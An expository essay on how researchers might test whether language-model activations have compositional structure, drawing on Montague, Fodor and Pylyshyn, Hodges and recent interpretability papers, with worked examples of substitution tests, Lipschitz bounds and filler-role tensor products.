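# Testing for compositional structure in the intermediate activations of language models

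## What compositional structure in activations means

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To make its prediction, it first turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Activations have compositional structure if the list for a complex expression, such as "red car" or "the doctor helped the lawyer", follows from the lists for its parts by a general rule. They lack it if the model instead stores many separate special cases that produce sensible output. A general rule and a set of special cases can produce similar output on familiar expressions, but only the rule carries over to new words and combinations.

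The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks. It is also the latest form of a dispute among philosophers and cognitive scientists since the 1980s about whether such networks can combine ideas systematically.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between token positions, and then a small network processes each position separately. Each of these steps adds its result to the vector it receives, so every position accumulates a running total from the first layer to the last, called the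 residual stream. Strictly, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position while the model processes a text. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

In the sentence "the doctor helped the lawyer", the activation at "lawyer" mostly reflects the word itself in the earliest layers. In later layers, it can carry information about the whole sentence, because attention can bring in information from "doctor" and "helped". The activation at "doctor" contains nothing about the lawyer, because in models that generate text, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. "The activation of a phrase" therefore means the activation at a chosen layer and position, most often the last token of the phrase. A test may succeed at one layer and fail at another.

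### From a principle about meaning to an equation about vectors

The idea of compositional structure comes from the study of language. The principle of compositionality states that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the whole expression means (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compositionality*, 2004). If "biblioklept" and "book thief" are synonyms, then "biblioklepts steal" and "book thieves steal" must mean the same. The principle is often named after the logician Gottlob Frege, but *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) points out that Frege never explicitly formulated it and that Rudolf Carnap was the first philosopher to do so. The paper also distinguishes two readings of the principle. On the first, the parts and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole, however anybody arrives at it. On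 the second, language users work out the meaning of the whole by assembling the meanings of the parts. A language can satisfy the principle on the first reading even if a particular user doesn't work out meanings this way.

In 1970 the logician Richard Montague gave the principle a mathematical form. Write ∘ for a grammatical operation that joins two expressions, [e] for the meaning of an expression e, and • for an operation on meanings. Then the principle requires that

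[e1 ∘ e2] = [e1] • [e2]

The left side joins the expressions and then takes the meaning of the result, while the right side takes the two meanings first and then joins them. A map is a homomorphism if the two sides are always equal. The encyclopedia illustrates this with the operation that puts a noun phrase in front of a verb phrase. Let [Caesar] be the man Caesar and [conquered Gaul] be the set of people who conquered Gaul. The matching operation • checks whether the man belongs to the set, and returns "true". For Cicero, the same operation returns "false". Each grammatical operation needs its own •, but the • for this one must work for every name and every verb phrase.

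The equation can be applied to a language model if [e] stands for an activation instead of a meaning. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) takes this step for neural representations in general, and suggests that compositionality is then a matter of degree. That seems right for activations, since the two sides of the equation are unlikely to be exactly equal. The operation • becomes a composition rule, a function that takes the activations of the parts and gives the activation of the whole.

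*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives toy examples that can be checked by hand. In one, the letters A, B and C are coded as 1, 2 and 3, and the rule for a pair of letters is to list their codes in order, so "CA" becomes [3, 1] and "AC" becomes [1, 3]. In another, the rule is addition. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then the vector for "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. Both rules satisfy Montague's equation exactly. But addition gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector, because a sum does not depend on order. The result is a bag of concepts, which records which concepts are present but not how they relate. A model could therefore satisfy the equation and still fail to represent who chased whom. Which differences in meaning the vectors should keep is a separate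 choice, which depends on congruence, a sameness that survives substitution. One of several ways to preserve order is to multiply each word's vector by a vector for its position.

We should not expect the activations of a real model to be as legible as [3, 1]. McCoy and colleagues note that stretching, rotating and shifting the space in which such vectors lie can make the individual numbers meaningless to a human reader while keeping the arrangement of the points regular. Later layers can easily undo such a transformation, but a person needs a test to find the structure because it isn't visible in the numbers.

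### Rules that use only shared properties

Montague's equation is a weak constraint because it requires only that • be a function, and a function can be a list of unrelated entries. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) remark in *Compositionality decomposed* that the principle is formally vacuous without a theory of syntax and of meaning, since one can treat every expression as a single part with its own meaning and never violate the principle.

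Russin and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a language has ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred possible sentences. One speaker knows the meaning of each of the twenty words and a rule for combining a name with a predicate. Another has memorized the meaning of each sentence separately. The two speakers behave identically on those hundred sentences. Most people would say that only the speaker with the rule composes anything, but the equation alone does not capture why.

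What it leaves out is generality. A composition rule should depend only on what all the words in a given position have in common, such as being a noun or being the agent (the one who acts), and not on which word it happens to be. Call these the shared properties. There is a precise way of saying that a rule uses nothing else, and the passive shows it well. Let the rule turn active sentences into passive ones:

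"the doctor helped the lawyer" → "the lawyer was helped by the doctor"

Now exchange the two nouns, "doctor" for "lawyer" and "lawyer" for "doctor". Doing so after the rule has applied gives "the doctor was helped by the lawyer". Doing so beforehand gives "the lawyer helped the doctor", and the rule turns this into "the doctor was helped by the lawyer". The results agree. In general, the condition is

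passive(exchange(x)) = exchange(passive(x))

for every active sentence x and every exchange of nouns within the class. If the order of the two steps never makes a difference, the identity of the nouns cannot have influenced what the rule did with them.

A different rule might keep a separate entry for each agent, with the ordinary passive for "doctor" and the pattern "X received help from the lawyer" for "lawyer". Applying this rule to the original sentence and then exchanging the nouns gives "the doctor was helped by the lawyer". Exchanging the nouns first gives "the doctor received help from the lawyer". Both outputs are good English with about the right meaning, so a casual check of the model's answers would accept them. But the rule fails the exchange condition, because the form it produces depends on which noun is the agent.

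The condition's usefulness depends on which words are exchanged. The passive of "the doctor helped the lawyers" is "the lawyers were helped by the doctor". Exchanging "doctor" and "lawyers" in the passive produces the ungrammatical "the doctor were helped by the lawyers", whereas exchanging them in the active and then forming the passive gives "the doctor was helped by the lawyers". The results differ because the rule legitimately depends on whether a noun is singular or plural, and these two nouns differ in number. Whoever runs such a test therefore has to decide beforehand which properties the rule may use, and exchange only words that agree in them.

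A template with blanks has the required generality by construction. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "the program was translated by a compiler" with the formula translated(a compiler, the program), and then presents "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". Large language models continue with chased(a small black cat, my big dog). The template is "x was V by y" → V(y, x), where x, V and y stand for whatever fills those positions. The paper also includes tasks built from random strings of meaningless symbols, so that models cannot get the answer from associations between familiar words.

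A table whose entries all follow the same pattern, like Evans's hundred entries, satisfies the exchange condition for every word it contains. Telling such a table from a rule therefore requires a word that the table doesn't have. Evans proposed teaching the speaker one sentence with a new name and then testing the name with the other nine predicates, which only a speaker with the rule will understand. The counterpart in work on activations is the held-out filler test, in which researchers fit a rule or a probe on some words and try it on others.

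McCoy and colleagues raise the same alternative for language models. A model might have one vector for "cats as subject" and another, unrelated one for "cats as object", and add up whichever apply. This would solve the problem of word order, but it would need a vector for every combination of word and position. A thousand nouns and ten positions would take 10,000 vectors, whereas a scheme that combines a vector for each noun with a vector for each position would need only 1,010. They think the alternative is unlikely because it needs so many vectors. The better evidence against it is that a rule they fitted on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject also worked on sentences in which it was. This could hardly have happened if the vector for "scientist as subject" were unrelated to all the others.

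### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The classic argument that a thinking system needs general rules of this kind comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observe that anyone who knows English and can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They call this systematicity. It would be surprising if people learned languages from a phrase book, since one can memorise any line of a phrase book without the rest. But it is what one would predict if sentences have parts and the same rules combine the parts in every case. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought is systematic too, since anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John. They conclude that the mental representations behind these two thoughts must consist of the same parts.

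They draw from this a picture of the mind, which they call Classical, with two commitments. The first is that mental representations have constituents, and the content of the whole depends on the contents of the constituents and their arrangement. The second is that mental processes are sensitive to that structure, meaning that they apply to a representation because of its form. Their example is an inference that takes anything of the form P&Q and delivers P, whether P is a single letter or a long formula. They contrast this with a small network in which a node labeled "A&B" excites a node labeled "A". The network gets from A&B to A as reliably as the Classical machine does, but the node for A&B has no part that represents A. The labels are there for the theorist's convenience, and changing them would not affect how the network runs. Getting from C&D to C would take another pair of nodes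 and another connection, so each inference of this form would again need a separate entry.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the connectionists of their day, who modelled the mind with neural networks, were proposing machines of this sort. They allowed that a network might implement a Classical system, much as transistors implement a computer program, but they thought we would then learn about the underlying machinery and nothing new about thought.

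One reply accepts that thought needs structure but denies that networks lack it. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to represent structure in neural networks, so its absence could not be what separated the two camps. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) recounts that Smolensky showed in 1990 how to embed symbolic structures in vectors without loss. This shows that networks can have such structure, but not whether a network trained on text has it without being designed to.

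The other reply challenges the inference itself. Systematic behaviour is evidence for compositional internals only if nothing else explains it as well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several things that might. Speakers could compute what a sentence means from the words themselves, not just from the words' meanings. They could also work out "the dog is awake" with the help of whole sentences they already understand, such as "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake". The encyclopedia now adds language models to the list. They handle sentences they have never met, after training on far more text than any person encounters. If they turned out to encode nothing like a compositional semantics, they would show that compositional behaviour can arise without one. The behaviour is also less uniform than Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest. It is far from obvious that someone who understands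 "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch".

For language models, I would give this last kind of reply the most weight. It implies that neither good nor patchy behaviour settles whether a model's internals are compositional.

Evans thought the internal states of human speakers could be inspected only in principle, but every activation in a language model can be inspected in practice. Researchers can therefore study the internals themselves by experiment.

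### Three claims and three kinds of test

Writers on compositionality in language models often conflate three claims. A model behaves compositionally if it gives the right output for new combinations of familiar parts. Its activations have compositional structure if a general rule gives the activation of a whole from the activations of its parts. The model uses that structure if its later computation, and so its output, depends on it. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, make nearly the same distinctions for human speakers, which they call outcome, state and process compositionality. Their example of behaviour that may look compositional without any compositional structure or process producing it is "better late than never", which a linguist can analyse word by word but most speakers have probably memorised.

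Evans's speaker with a hundred entries shows compositional behaviour without compositional structure. Structure can also occur without the behaviour. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, cite several studies in which compositional representations did not lead to compositional behaviour, and they describe such representations as necessary but not sufficient for the behaviour. The studies support "not sufficient", but "necessary" is harder to defend, because a large enough lookup table can produce the same behaviour over any finite set of sentences.

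The easiest case to overlook is structure that the model does not use. Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a perfectly regular trace of who helped whom can persist through many layers without any of them using it. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's account, a system that contains structured expressions is not Classical if its operation does not depend on their structure.

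The tests divide along similar lines:

- Fitting estimates a composition rule from examples and measures how well it predicts the activations of other expressions.
- Probing trains a small model, the probe, to read a property such as "the doctor is the agent" off an activation.
- Intervening alters an activation and checks whether the output changes as the supposed structure predicts.

Fitting and probing give evidence about whether the activations have compositional structure, but testing whether the model uses that structure requires intervening on it. For instance, McCoy and colleagues edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object. The network then behaves as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

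## Choosing which sameness of meaning the activations should preserve

Montague's equation requires two results to be equal, so testing it requires a standard for when two meanings are the same. For human languages, linguists can use speakers' judgments of synonymy. For activations, a tester has to choose a standard looser than exact equality of vectors. Different phrases almost never produce identical vectors, so under exact equality some composition rule satisfies the equation whatever the model does. The same activations can pass under one looser standard and fail under another.

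### Synonymy and substitution

If "doctor" and "physician" mean the same, and the meanings of the parts fix the meaning of the whole, then "the doctor helped the lawyer" and "the physician helped the lawyer" must mean the same. A sameness relation that survives substitution in this way is a congruence. Writing ≡ for "means the same as", the requirement is

if e1 ≡ f1 and e2 ≡ f2, then e1 ∘ e2 ≡ f1 ∘ f2

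whenever both combinations have a meaning. The proviso matters because near-synonyms don't always fit the same slots. English allows "a sleeping child" but not "an asleep child", so this pair puts no constraint on ≡.

The logician Wilfrid Hodges proved in *Formal Features of Compositionality* (2001) that an assignment of meanings is compositional exactly when synonymy is a congruence. He needed one assumption, that the parts of a meaningful expression have meanings too. Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality I*, sketch a proof that runs as follows. Suppose a composition rule • exists, and suppose e1 ≡ f1 and e2 ≡ f2. Then

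[e1 ∘ e2] = [e1] • [e2] = [f1] • [f2] = [f1 ∘ f2]

The middle step holds because • receives the same two inputs on both sides. So synonymy is a congruence.

For the other direction, suppose synonymy is a congruence. Then we can define the rule • as follows. Given two meanings m1 and m2, pick any expressions e1 and e2 that have those meanings and can combine, and let m1 • m2 be the meaning of e1 ∘ e2. Congruence guarantees that the result is the same whichever such expressions we pick. If there are none, we can leave m1 • m2 undefined.

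The rule this construction produces is a lookup table, since it finds the meaning of a combination by looking up that combination. Hodges's theorem is therefore about whether any rule exists, not whether that rule is general. But the theorem makes it much easier to show that no rule exists. Instead of searching through candidate rules, we only need to find one case where swapping synonyms changes the meaning of the whole.

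Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, repeats an example from the linguists Groenendijk and Stokhof. "A man is walking in the park" is true in exactly the same situations as "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park". But if the next sentence is "He whistles", "he" refers to the man in the park after the first version and to nobody after the second. So if sentences with the same truth conditions have the same meaning, joining sentences into a text is not compositional. Groenendijk and Stokhof responded by changing the standard for sameness of meaning. In their "dynamic" semantics, the meaning of a sentence includes what it makes available to later sentences, so the two openings are not synonymous. The example is directly relevant to language models because they produce text by continuing it.

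### When no two activations are equal

If no two expressions have the same meaning, a composition rule trivially exists. Each expression is then synonymous only with itself, so substituting synonyms changes nothing. Synonymy is therefore a congruence, and a rule exists by Hodges's theorem. A rule also trivially exists if every expression has the same meaning. Pagin and Westerståhl list both cases among the weaknesses of the basic principle.

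Both cases occur in language models, and in neither is a successful fit evidence of composition. In the middle layers, two different phrases almost never produce exactly equal vectors, so some function from the activations of the parts to the activation of the whole exists for any model, even one that has memorised every phrase separately. Before the first attention step, the vector at "car" is the same in "red car" and "blue car", because no information about the colour has reached it. If the tester reads the phrase at its last token, a rule that ignores the adjective and returns the vector for "car" fits perfectly, leaving aside any signal for the word's position.

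*From compositional to systematic semantics*, by the computer scientist Wlodek Zadrozny, makes the problem look worse. It proves that any assignment of meanings, however irregular, can be turned into a compositional one from which the original meanings can be recovered. Zadrozny's example is "high seas", an idiom for the open sea, next to the regular "high wall". He replaces the meaning of "high" with a list that gives a high wall for "wall" and the open sea for "seas". Another entry stores the original meaning of "high". The meaning of any combination is now the result that one part's list gives for the other part, so the equation holds. In general these lists may have to contain themselves, and the proof uses a version of set theory that permits this.

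Westerståhl replies that Zadrozny's construction is unnecessary. If such changes of meaning are allowed, each expression's new meaning can simply be the pair of the expression itself and its old meaning. No two expressions then share a meaning, so the assignment is compositional, and the pair still contains the old meaning. Two synonyms that produce non-synonymous wholes are a counterexample to compositionality under the old meanings. Westerståhl says that with Zadrozny's lists "it disappeared for no interesting reason", because the lists give the two words different meanings.

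In *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, Lappin and Zadrozny answer that the lists can respect synonymy, depending on how it is defined. Two expressions might be synonyms because speakers judge that they mean the same, or because swapping one for the other never changes the meaning of a larger expression. A version of Zadrozny's construction gives the same list to any two expressions that are synonyms in the second sense. The only synonyms it separates are those that speakers judge to mean the same but that change the meaning of some larger expression when swapped. Any compositional assignment would have to separate these too.

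Both sides are right about this. Compositionality is a real constraint that the data can violate if the tester fixes the sameness relation in advance, but it cannot fail if the tester may refine the relation whenever a counterexample turns up. Activations are already refined in this way, because the activation for a phrase usually carries some trace of the exact words as well as their meaning, much like Westerståhl's pairs. A test that treated activations as the same only when they were exactly equal would therefore rule out every counterexample.

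The way a tester divides expressions into parts can introduce the same freedom. Westerståhl discusses Theo Janssen's theorem that any assignment of meanings can be made compositional by inventing a new grammar for the language. Werning (2005), in *Right and Wrong Reasons for Compositionality*, shows the appeal of a milder version. A color television shows colors, a color consultant gives advice about them, and an oak television has an oak case. The visible words don't determine how the two nouns are related. A tester can preserve compositionality by positing a silent part that supplies the relation, but without limits on which silent parts are allowed, the same method can make any assignment of meanings compositional.

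Werning suggests ruling out the trivial case by requiring that at least two different expressions share a meaning. That is too little for a test on activations. One could merge a single pair of sentences that never occur inside larger expressions, and every other expression could still have a meaning of its own. A serious requirement has to name many pairs that should count as the same. (Two further remedies are to restrict the form of the composition rule, as Zadrozny himself proposes, and to run held-out filler tests.)

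### Why a threshold does not repair the problem

If two activations count as the same whenever they are closer than some threshold, sameness is not transitive. Suppose that three activations lie on a line at 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and the threshold is 1. The activation at 0 is then the same as the one at 0.8, and the one at 0.8 is the same as the one at 1.6, but the activations at 0 and 1.6 are different. Hodges's theorem applies only if sameness of meaning is transitive, because the proof sorts expressions into separate groups, one for each meaning, and defines • on the groups, whereas a threshold gives overlapping neighbourhoods.

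One could force transitivity by counting two activations as the same if a chain of short steps connects them. Westerståhl, in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, notes that in a chain of ambiguous words where each shares a meaning with the next, the words at the two ends may have no meaning in common. With thousands of activations, the chains may well connect nearly everything, which leads to the other trivial case, in which all expressions mean the same. Dividing the space into boxes also gives a transitive relation, but an arbitrary one. With boxes of width 1, the point 0.99 counts as the same as 0.01 but not the same as 1.01.

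It is better to give up the yes-or-no relation and require that small changes in a part produce bounded changes in the whole. Let a(e) be the activation of a part e, and let w(e, g) be the activation of the whole that combines e with g. The condition is

‖w(e, g) − w(f, g)‖ ≤ K · ‖a(e) − a(f)‖

where the bars measure distance and K is a single number that has to work for all the words in the test. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. A matching condition, with its own constant, covers changes in g. If two parts have exactly the same activation, the right side is zero, so the wholes must be the same too, and the condition includes ordinary congruence as a special case.

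Suppose the activations of "doctor" and "physician" lie 0.5 apart, and those of "the doctor helped the lawyer" and "the physician helped the lawyer" lie 0.6 apart. K must then be at least 1.2. A model that stored the two sentences as unrelated items might place them 30 apart, and K would have to be at least 60. If K is 2 and a phrase sits inside three successively larger phrases, the bound allows a small change in the phrase's activations to grow by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so a tolerance that suits short phrases may be too loose for long ones.

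The condition can also be met trivially. For any finite list of expressions whose parts have distinct activations, setting K to the largest ratio in the data satisfies it. The size of K therefore has to be compared with a baseline. One suitable baseline is the K computed after shuffling the wholes, so that each part is paired with another part's sentence. If the real K is not clearly smaller than the shuffled one, nearness among the parts does not carry over to the wholes.

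Even requiring a small K rules out little. Addition satisfies the condition with K = 1, because moving one of two vectors moves their sum by the same amount, but it produces only a bag of concepts. Any test of this kind therefore needs pairs that should stay apart as well as pairs that should stay close.

### Candidate relations

Testers can choose from at least five kinds of sameness of meaning, and their choice determines which pairs belong on which list.

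The coarsest option is sameness of reference. Two names have the same reference if they pick out the same thing, and for Frege the reference of a whole sentence is its truth value. Frege also saw that swapping two names for the same thing can turn a true report into a false one. *Compositionality in Context* (Baltag, van Benthem and Westerståhl, 2020) retells his example of the Babylonians, who discovered that the Morning Star is the Evening Star but did not discover that the Morning Star is the Morning Star, though both names refer to the same planet.

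Sameness of truth conditions is stricter, since it requires two sentences to have the same truth value in every possible situation, not only the actual one. It handles the passive well but fails in the example of the man in the park. It also has trouble with reports of belief, for which Westerståhl gives the standard argument. Even when two sentences are synonymous, "John believes that" may be true when followed by one and false when followed by the other, because John may not know that they mean the same.

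Two expressions are paraphrases if competent speakers accept that they say the same thing in other words, so the relation depends heavily on how strict those speakers are. Pagin and Westerståhl discuss a very strict version due to Carnap, on which two expressions are synonymous only if they have the same structure and differ at most by synonyms for single words. This version is a congruence by construction, but it does not count "brother" and "male sibling" as synonymous, or "John loves Susan" and "Susan is loved by John". Speakers ordinarily accept both pairs as paraphrases, but everyday paraphrase is hardly transitive, since a long chain of acceptable paraphrases can end with a very different meaning.

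The other two candidates come from the model instead of the speaker. Two texts have the same next-token distribution if the model gives every possible next token the same probability after each. Anyone can compute this, but it isn't a congruence, because two texts can have the same next-token distribution and then have different ones once the same words are added to both. After "The doctor helped the lawyer." and "The lawyer helped the doctor.", a model may well give similar probabilities to the words that could open a new sentence. But its predictions should be quite different once "The one who received help was the" is added to each text.

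The fifth candidate, sameness of effect on the model's later computation, repairs this by considering every continuation, not just the next token. The idea comes from Hodges. As Baltag and colleagues explain, he starts with any assignment of values to some expressions. He counts two parts as equivalent if they fit into the same contexts and swapping one for the other never changes the value of the whole. This relation is a congruence even if the original values were not compositional. If e and f are interchangeable in every context, then so are e ∘ g and f ∘ g, because "combine it with g, then put the result in context C" is itself a context for e and f.

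For a language model, the values can be its output probabilities, and the contexts can be the surrounding texts. A tester can also apply the idea directly to activations by exchanging two of them while the model runs and comparing the outputs. The result then depends a good deal on the position of the exchange. If later tokens can get the same information from "doctor" earlier in the sentence, exchanging the activation at "lawyer" for another may have no effect, even though the two activations contain quite different information.

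The set of contexts has to be limited, or the relation becomes trivial again. Suppose one of the contexts is an instruction to repeat the last sentence word for word. A model that can do this gives different outputs for any two different sentences, so no two of them count as the same. A tester who cares about who helped whom should leave such contexts out. But the proof that the relation is a congruence only works if, for every allowed context C and permitted part g, the context "combine with g, then put in C" is also allowed.

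The table shows how differently the candidate relations group seven sentences. Sentences with the same letter in a column count as the same under that relation. In the example situation, the doctor helped the lawyer, the lawyer did not help the doctor, and the doctor is Maria's neighbour. Ann believes that the doctor helped the lawyer, but she has never learned that a physician is a doctor, so on the usual view the report that she believes the physician helped the lawyer is false.

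| Sentence | Same truth value | Same truth conditions | Everyday paraphrase | Exactly the same next-token distribution | Same answers about who helped whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor helped the lawyer. | A | A | A | A | A |
| The lawyer was helped by the doctor. | A | A | A | B | A |
| The physician helped the lawyer. | A | A | A | C | B |
| Maria's neighbour helped the lawyer. | A | B | B | D | C |
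| The lawyer helped the doctor. | B | C | C | E | D |
| Ann believes that the doctor helped the lawyer. | A | D | D | F | A |
| Ann believes that the physician helped the lawyer. | B | E | D | G | B |

The last column approximates sameness of effect using only two follow-up texts, "The one who gave help was" and "The one who received help was". It compares only the model's top answer, which is assumed to be the noun that the sentence supplies. The column for next tokens is based on the assumption that no two distributions are exactly equal, as one should expect of any real model.

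The table shows a failure of substitution, and no composition rule is needed to see it. The doctor sentence and the physician sentence have the same letter under truth value and under truth conditions, but the two reports of Ann's belief do not. Neither relation is therefore a congruence for a language that contains "believes that". Everyday paraphrase avoids this failure because most people would accept one belief report as a restatement of the other, but it then treats the two reports as the same even though they may differ in truth value. Frege avoided the failure differently, by holding that a sentence inside a belief report contributes its sense, or way of presenting things, instead of its usual reference.

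The next-token column avoids the failure by giving each sentence its own letter, which is the trivial case again. The answer column avoids it because the model answers "the doctor" for one sentence and "the physician" for the other, so the two don't count as the same under that relation. The answer column also groups Ann's belief about the doctor with the plain fact, since neither follow-up asks whether the help really occurred. A third follow-up asking this would separate them.

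A good model should therefore not give synonyms the same activation. If it did, it could not later treat the two reports about Ann differently, or repeat the sentence it had read word for word. A test can reasonably require that synonyms' activations differ only in ways that don't affect how the model computes who helped whom. For a test of who did what to whom, the best standard seems to be that two expressions have the same effect across a stated set of contexts. Paraphrase is an easy way to find pairs to try. Sameness of truth conditions is still useful for choosing active and passive pairs, but not for sentences inside belief reports.

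### When two explanations are the same

All five candidates compare texts or their activations. Researchers also compare explanations of a model, which is a separate problem. Two people may agree that a model treats an active sentence and its passive alike but disagree about how it does so. Two works from 2026 propose standards for explanations.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps that preserve them. They describe a model by a wiring diagram, which records the components and the connections between them, together with the function that each component computes. The diagram is the model's syntax and the functions are its semantics. A human description of a component can come from either. Let F(x) be the function that component x computes, let I_S(x) be the description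 that x gets from its place in the diagram, and let I_C be a map from functions to descriptions. Their condition is

I_S(x) = I_C(F(x))

for every component. Going straight from the diagram to the description must give the same result as going through the function, and mathematicians then say that the maps commute. The exchange condition for the passive has the same form.

Suppose a researcher finds a component between the subject and the verb and labels it "passes on the agent". Someone else studies only the function the component computes, and finds that it passes on whichever noun comes first. In "the lawyer was helped by the doctor", the first noun is not the agent, so the two descriptions differ and the explanation fails the condition. The condition also implies that two components that compute the same function must get the same description, wherever they sit in the diagram.

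Gauderis and colleagues point out that describing every component as "a mathematical function" trivially satisfies the condition. They therefore also require that somebody could rebuild each component's function from its description, to within a tolerance ε on some measure of distance. Among the explanations that meet this requirement, they prefer the shortest.

The proposal leaves the user to decide what counts as a human description, which distance to use and how large ε may be. A tester faces the same decisions with activations, so the framework organises the choice of a sameness relation but does not determine it. The paper's claim that rebuilding every component recovers the behaviour of the whole model holds if the rebuilding is exact. If the rebuilding is only accurate to within a tolerance, small errors can grow as they pass from one component to the next, and a bound like K is needed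 to limit them.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two explanations, or "interpretations", as equivalent if they have the same implementations, meaning that each correctly explains every model the other does. This definition lets them test whether two models work alike without knowing how either works.

The procedure makes variants of each model by altering components that the task does not need. It then checks whether a model's activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other model. This should be true about half the time if the two models share an interpretation, and nearly always if they do not. The resulting score, called congruity, runs from 0 for models that are easy to tell apart to 1 for models that are not.

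Sun and Toneva first tried this on small transformers that they had programmed by hand to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sorted the numbers and two counted them, and each had 100 variants. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs. They also tested two families of older language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the two families use different components for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

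So the score tracks differences in method that accuracy cannot show, since all the hand-made programs were at least 96% accurate. But it is not evidence of compositional structure, because two models that used the same lookup table would count as equivalent.

Which mechanisms count as equivalent under this definition also depends on which interpretations and alignments the researcher allows, a choice that Sun and Toneva leave open. An alignment specifies which of the model's variables stand for which steps of the interpretation, and a model implements an interpretation only relative to an alignment. At one extreme, the interpretation has no intermediate steps and every alignment is allowed, so any mechanism with the right outputs implements it. At the other, the interpretation is the mechanism itself and only one alignment is allowed, so no other mechanism implements it.

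For real models, they count two interpretations as approximately equivalent if the two sets of implementations lie within a distance ε of each other. Like other distance thresholds, this one isn't transitive, since one interpretation can be within ε of a second, and the second within ε of a third, while the first and third are more than ε apart. Their theorems about activations avoid this problem by using a graded assumption of the kind described above, that a small change in the mechanism produces at most a proportional change in the activations.

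### What to write down before a test

Since each of these choices can turn a failure into a success, a tester should make them before looking at any activations. For a test of whether a model records who helped whom, the notes should cover the following:

- The expressions, and how they divide into parts. If the analysis needs a silent part, such as the relation in "color television", list it now.
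- The layer and token position at which to read each part and each whole, and whether the model reads a part by itself or inside the sentence.
- The sameness relation, with examples on both sides. "The doctor helped the lawyer" and its passive should count as the same. "The lawyer helped the doctor" should count as different, because without such pairs a bag of concepts would pass.
- The contexts in which sameness has to hold. Questions about who gave and who received help belong on the list, and instructions to repeat the sentence do not. Belief reports need an explicit decision.
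- The distance between activations, and the largest acceptable K, stated as a fraction of the K that comes from shuffled sentences.
- The result that would count as failure. For example, the tester might reject the hypothesis if the active sentence lies closer to the sentence with exchanged roles than to its own passive in more than one case out of ten.

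## Writing the composition rule as an equation

After deciding which expressions should count as the same, a tester has to specify what kind of function the composition rule is. The hypothesis that some function exists is too weak, because one always fits when no two activations are equal. Researchers have mostly considered three kinds of equation. One adds up a vector for each concept, another adds up products of fillers and roles, and a third applies a matrix specific to a particular word or relation.

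### Adding up concepts

The simplest rule gives every concept its own vector. If an expression contains concepts with vectors c1 to cn, its activation is

h = c1 + c2 + … + cn

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks encode information in roughly this way. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it with weights:

h = a1·v1 + a2·v2 + … + am·vm

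Here each v is a vector of length 1 for one feature, such as "red", and each a is a weight that measures how strongly that feature is present. A model can have more features than its activations have dimensions if few features are present at once and their vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. The dot product of h with a feature's vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is then approximately that feature's weight. Simple linear probes suit these activations because they do little more than take dot products.

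The equation predicts that swapping one concept for another always moves the activation by the same amount in the same direction:

h(red car) − h(blue car) = h(red truck) − h(blue truck)

If the vector for a phrase is the sum of the vectors for its words, then "red car" minus "blue car" equals "red truck" minus "blue truck". The vectors for "car" and "truck" cancel, so both sides equal the vector for "red" minus the vector for "blue". A sum also ignores word order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector.

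### Multiplying fillers by roles

Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show the problem and its best-known solution. Let dog = [1, 2], bites = [0, 1] and man = [3, 1]. Then

dog + bites + man = [4, 4] = man + bites + dog

and no later layer could work out from [4, 4] who bit whom.

Now give the roles vectors too, with agent = [1, 0] and patient = [1, 1]. The verb is the same in both sentences, so leave it out for the moment. The tensor product of a filler and a role, written f ⊗ r, is a table in which every entry of the filler multiplies every entry of the role. With a semicolon between the rows of the table,

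dog ⊗ agent = [1, 0; 2, 0]

man ⊗ patient = [3, 3; 1, 1]

The representation of "dog bites man" is the sum of these two tables, [4, 3; 3, 1]. For "man bites dog", the products are [3, 0; 1, 0] and [1, 1; 2, 2], which sum to [4, 1; 3, 2], so the two sentences now have different representations.

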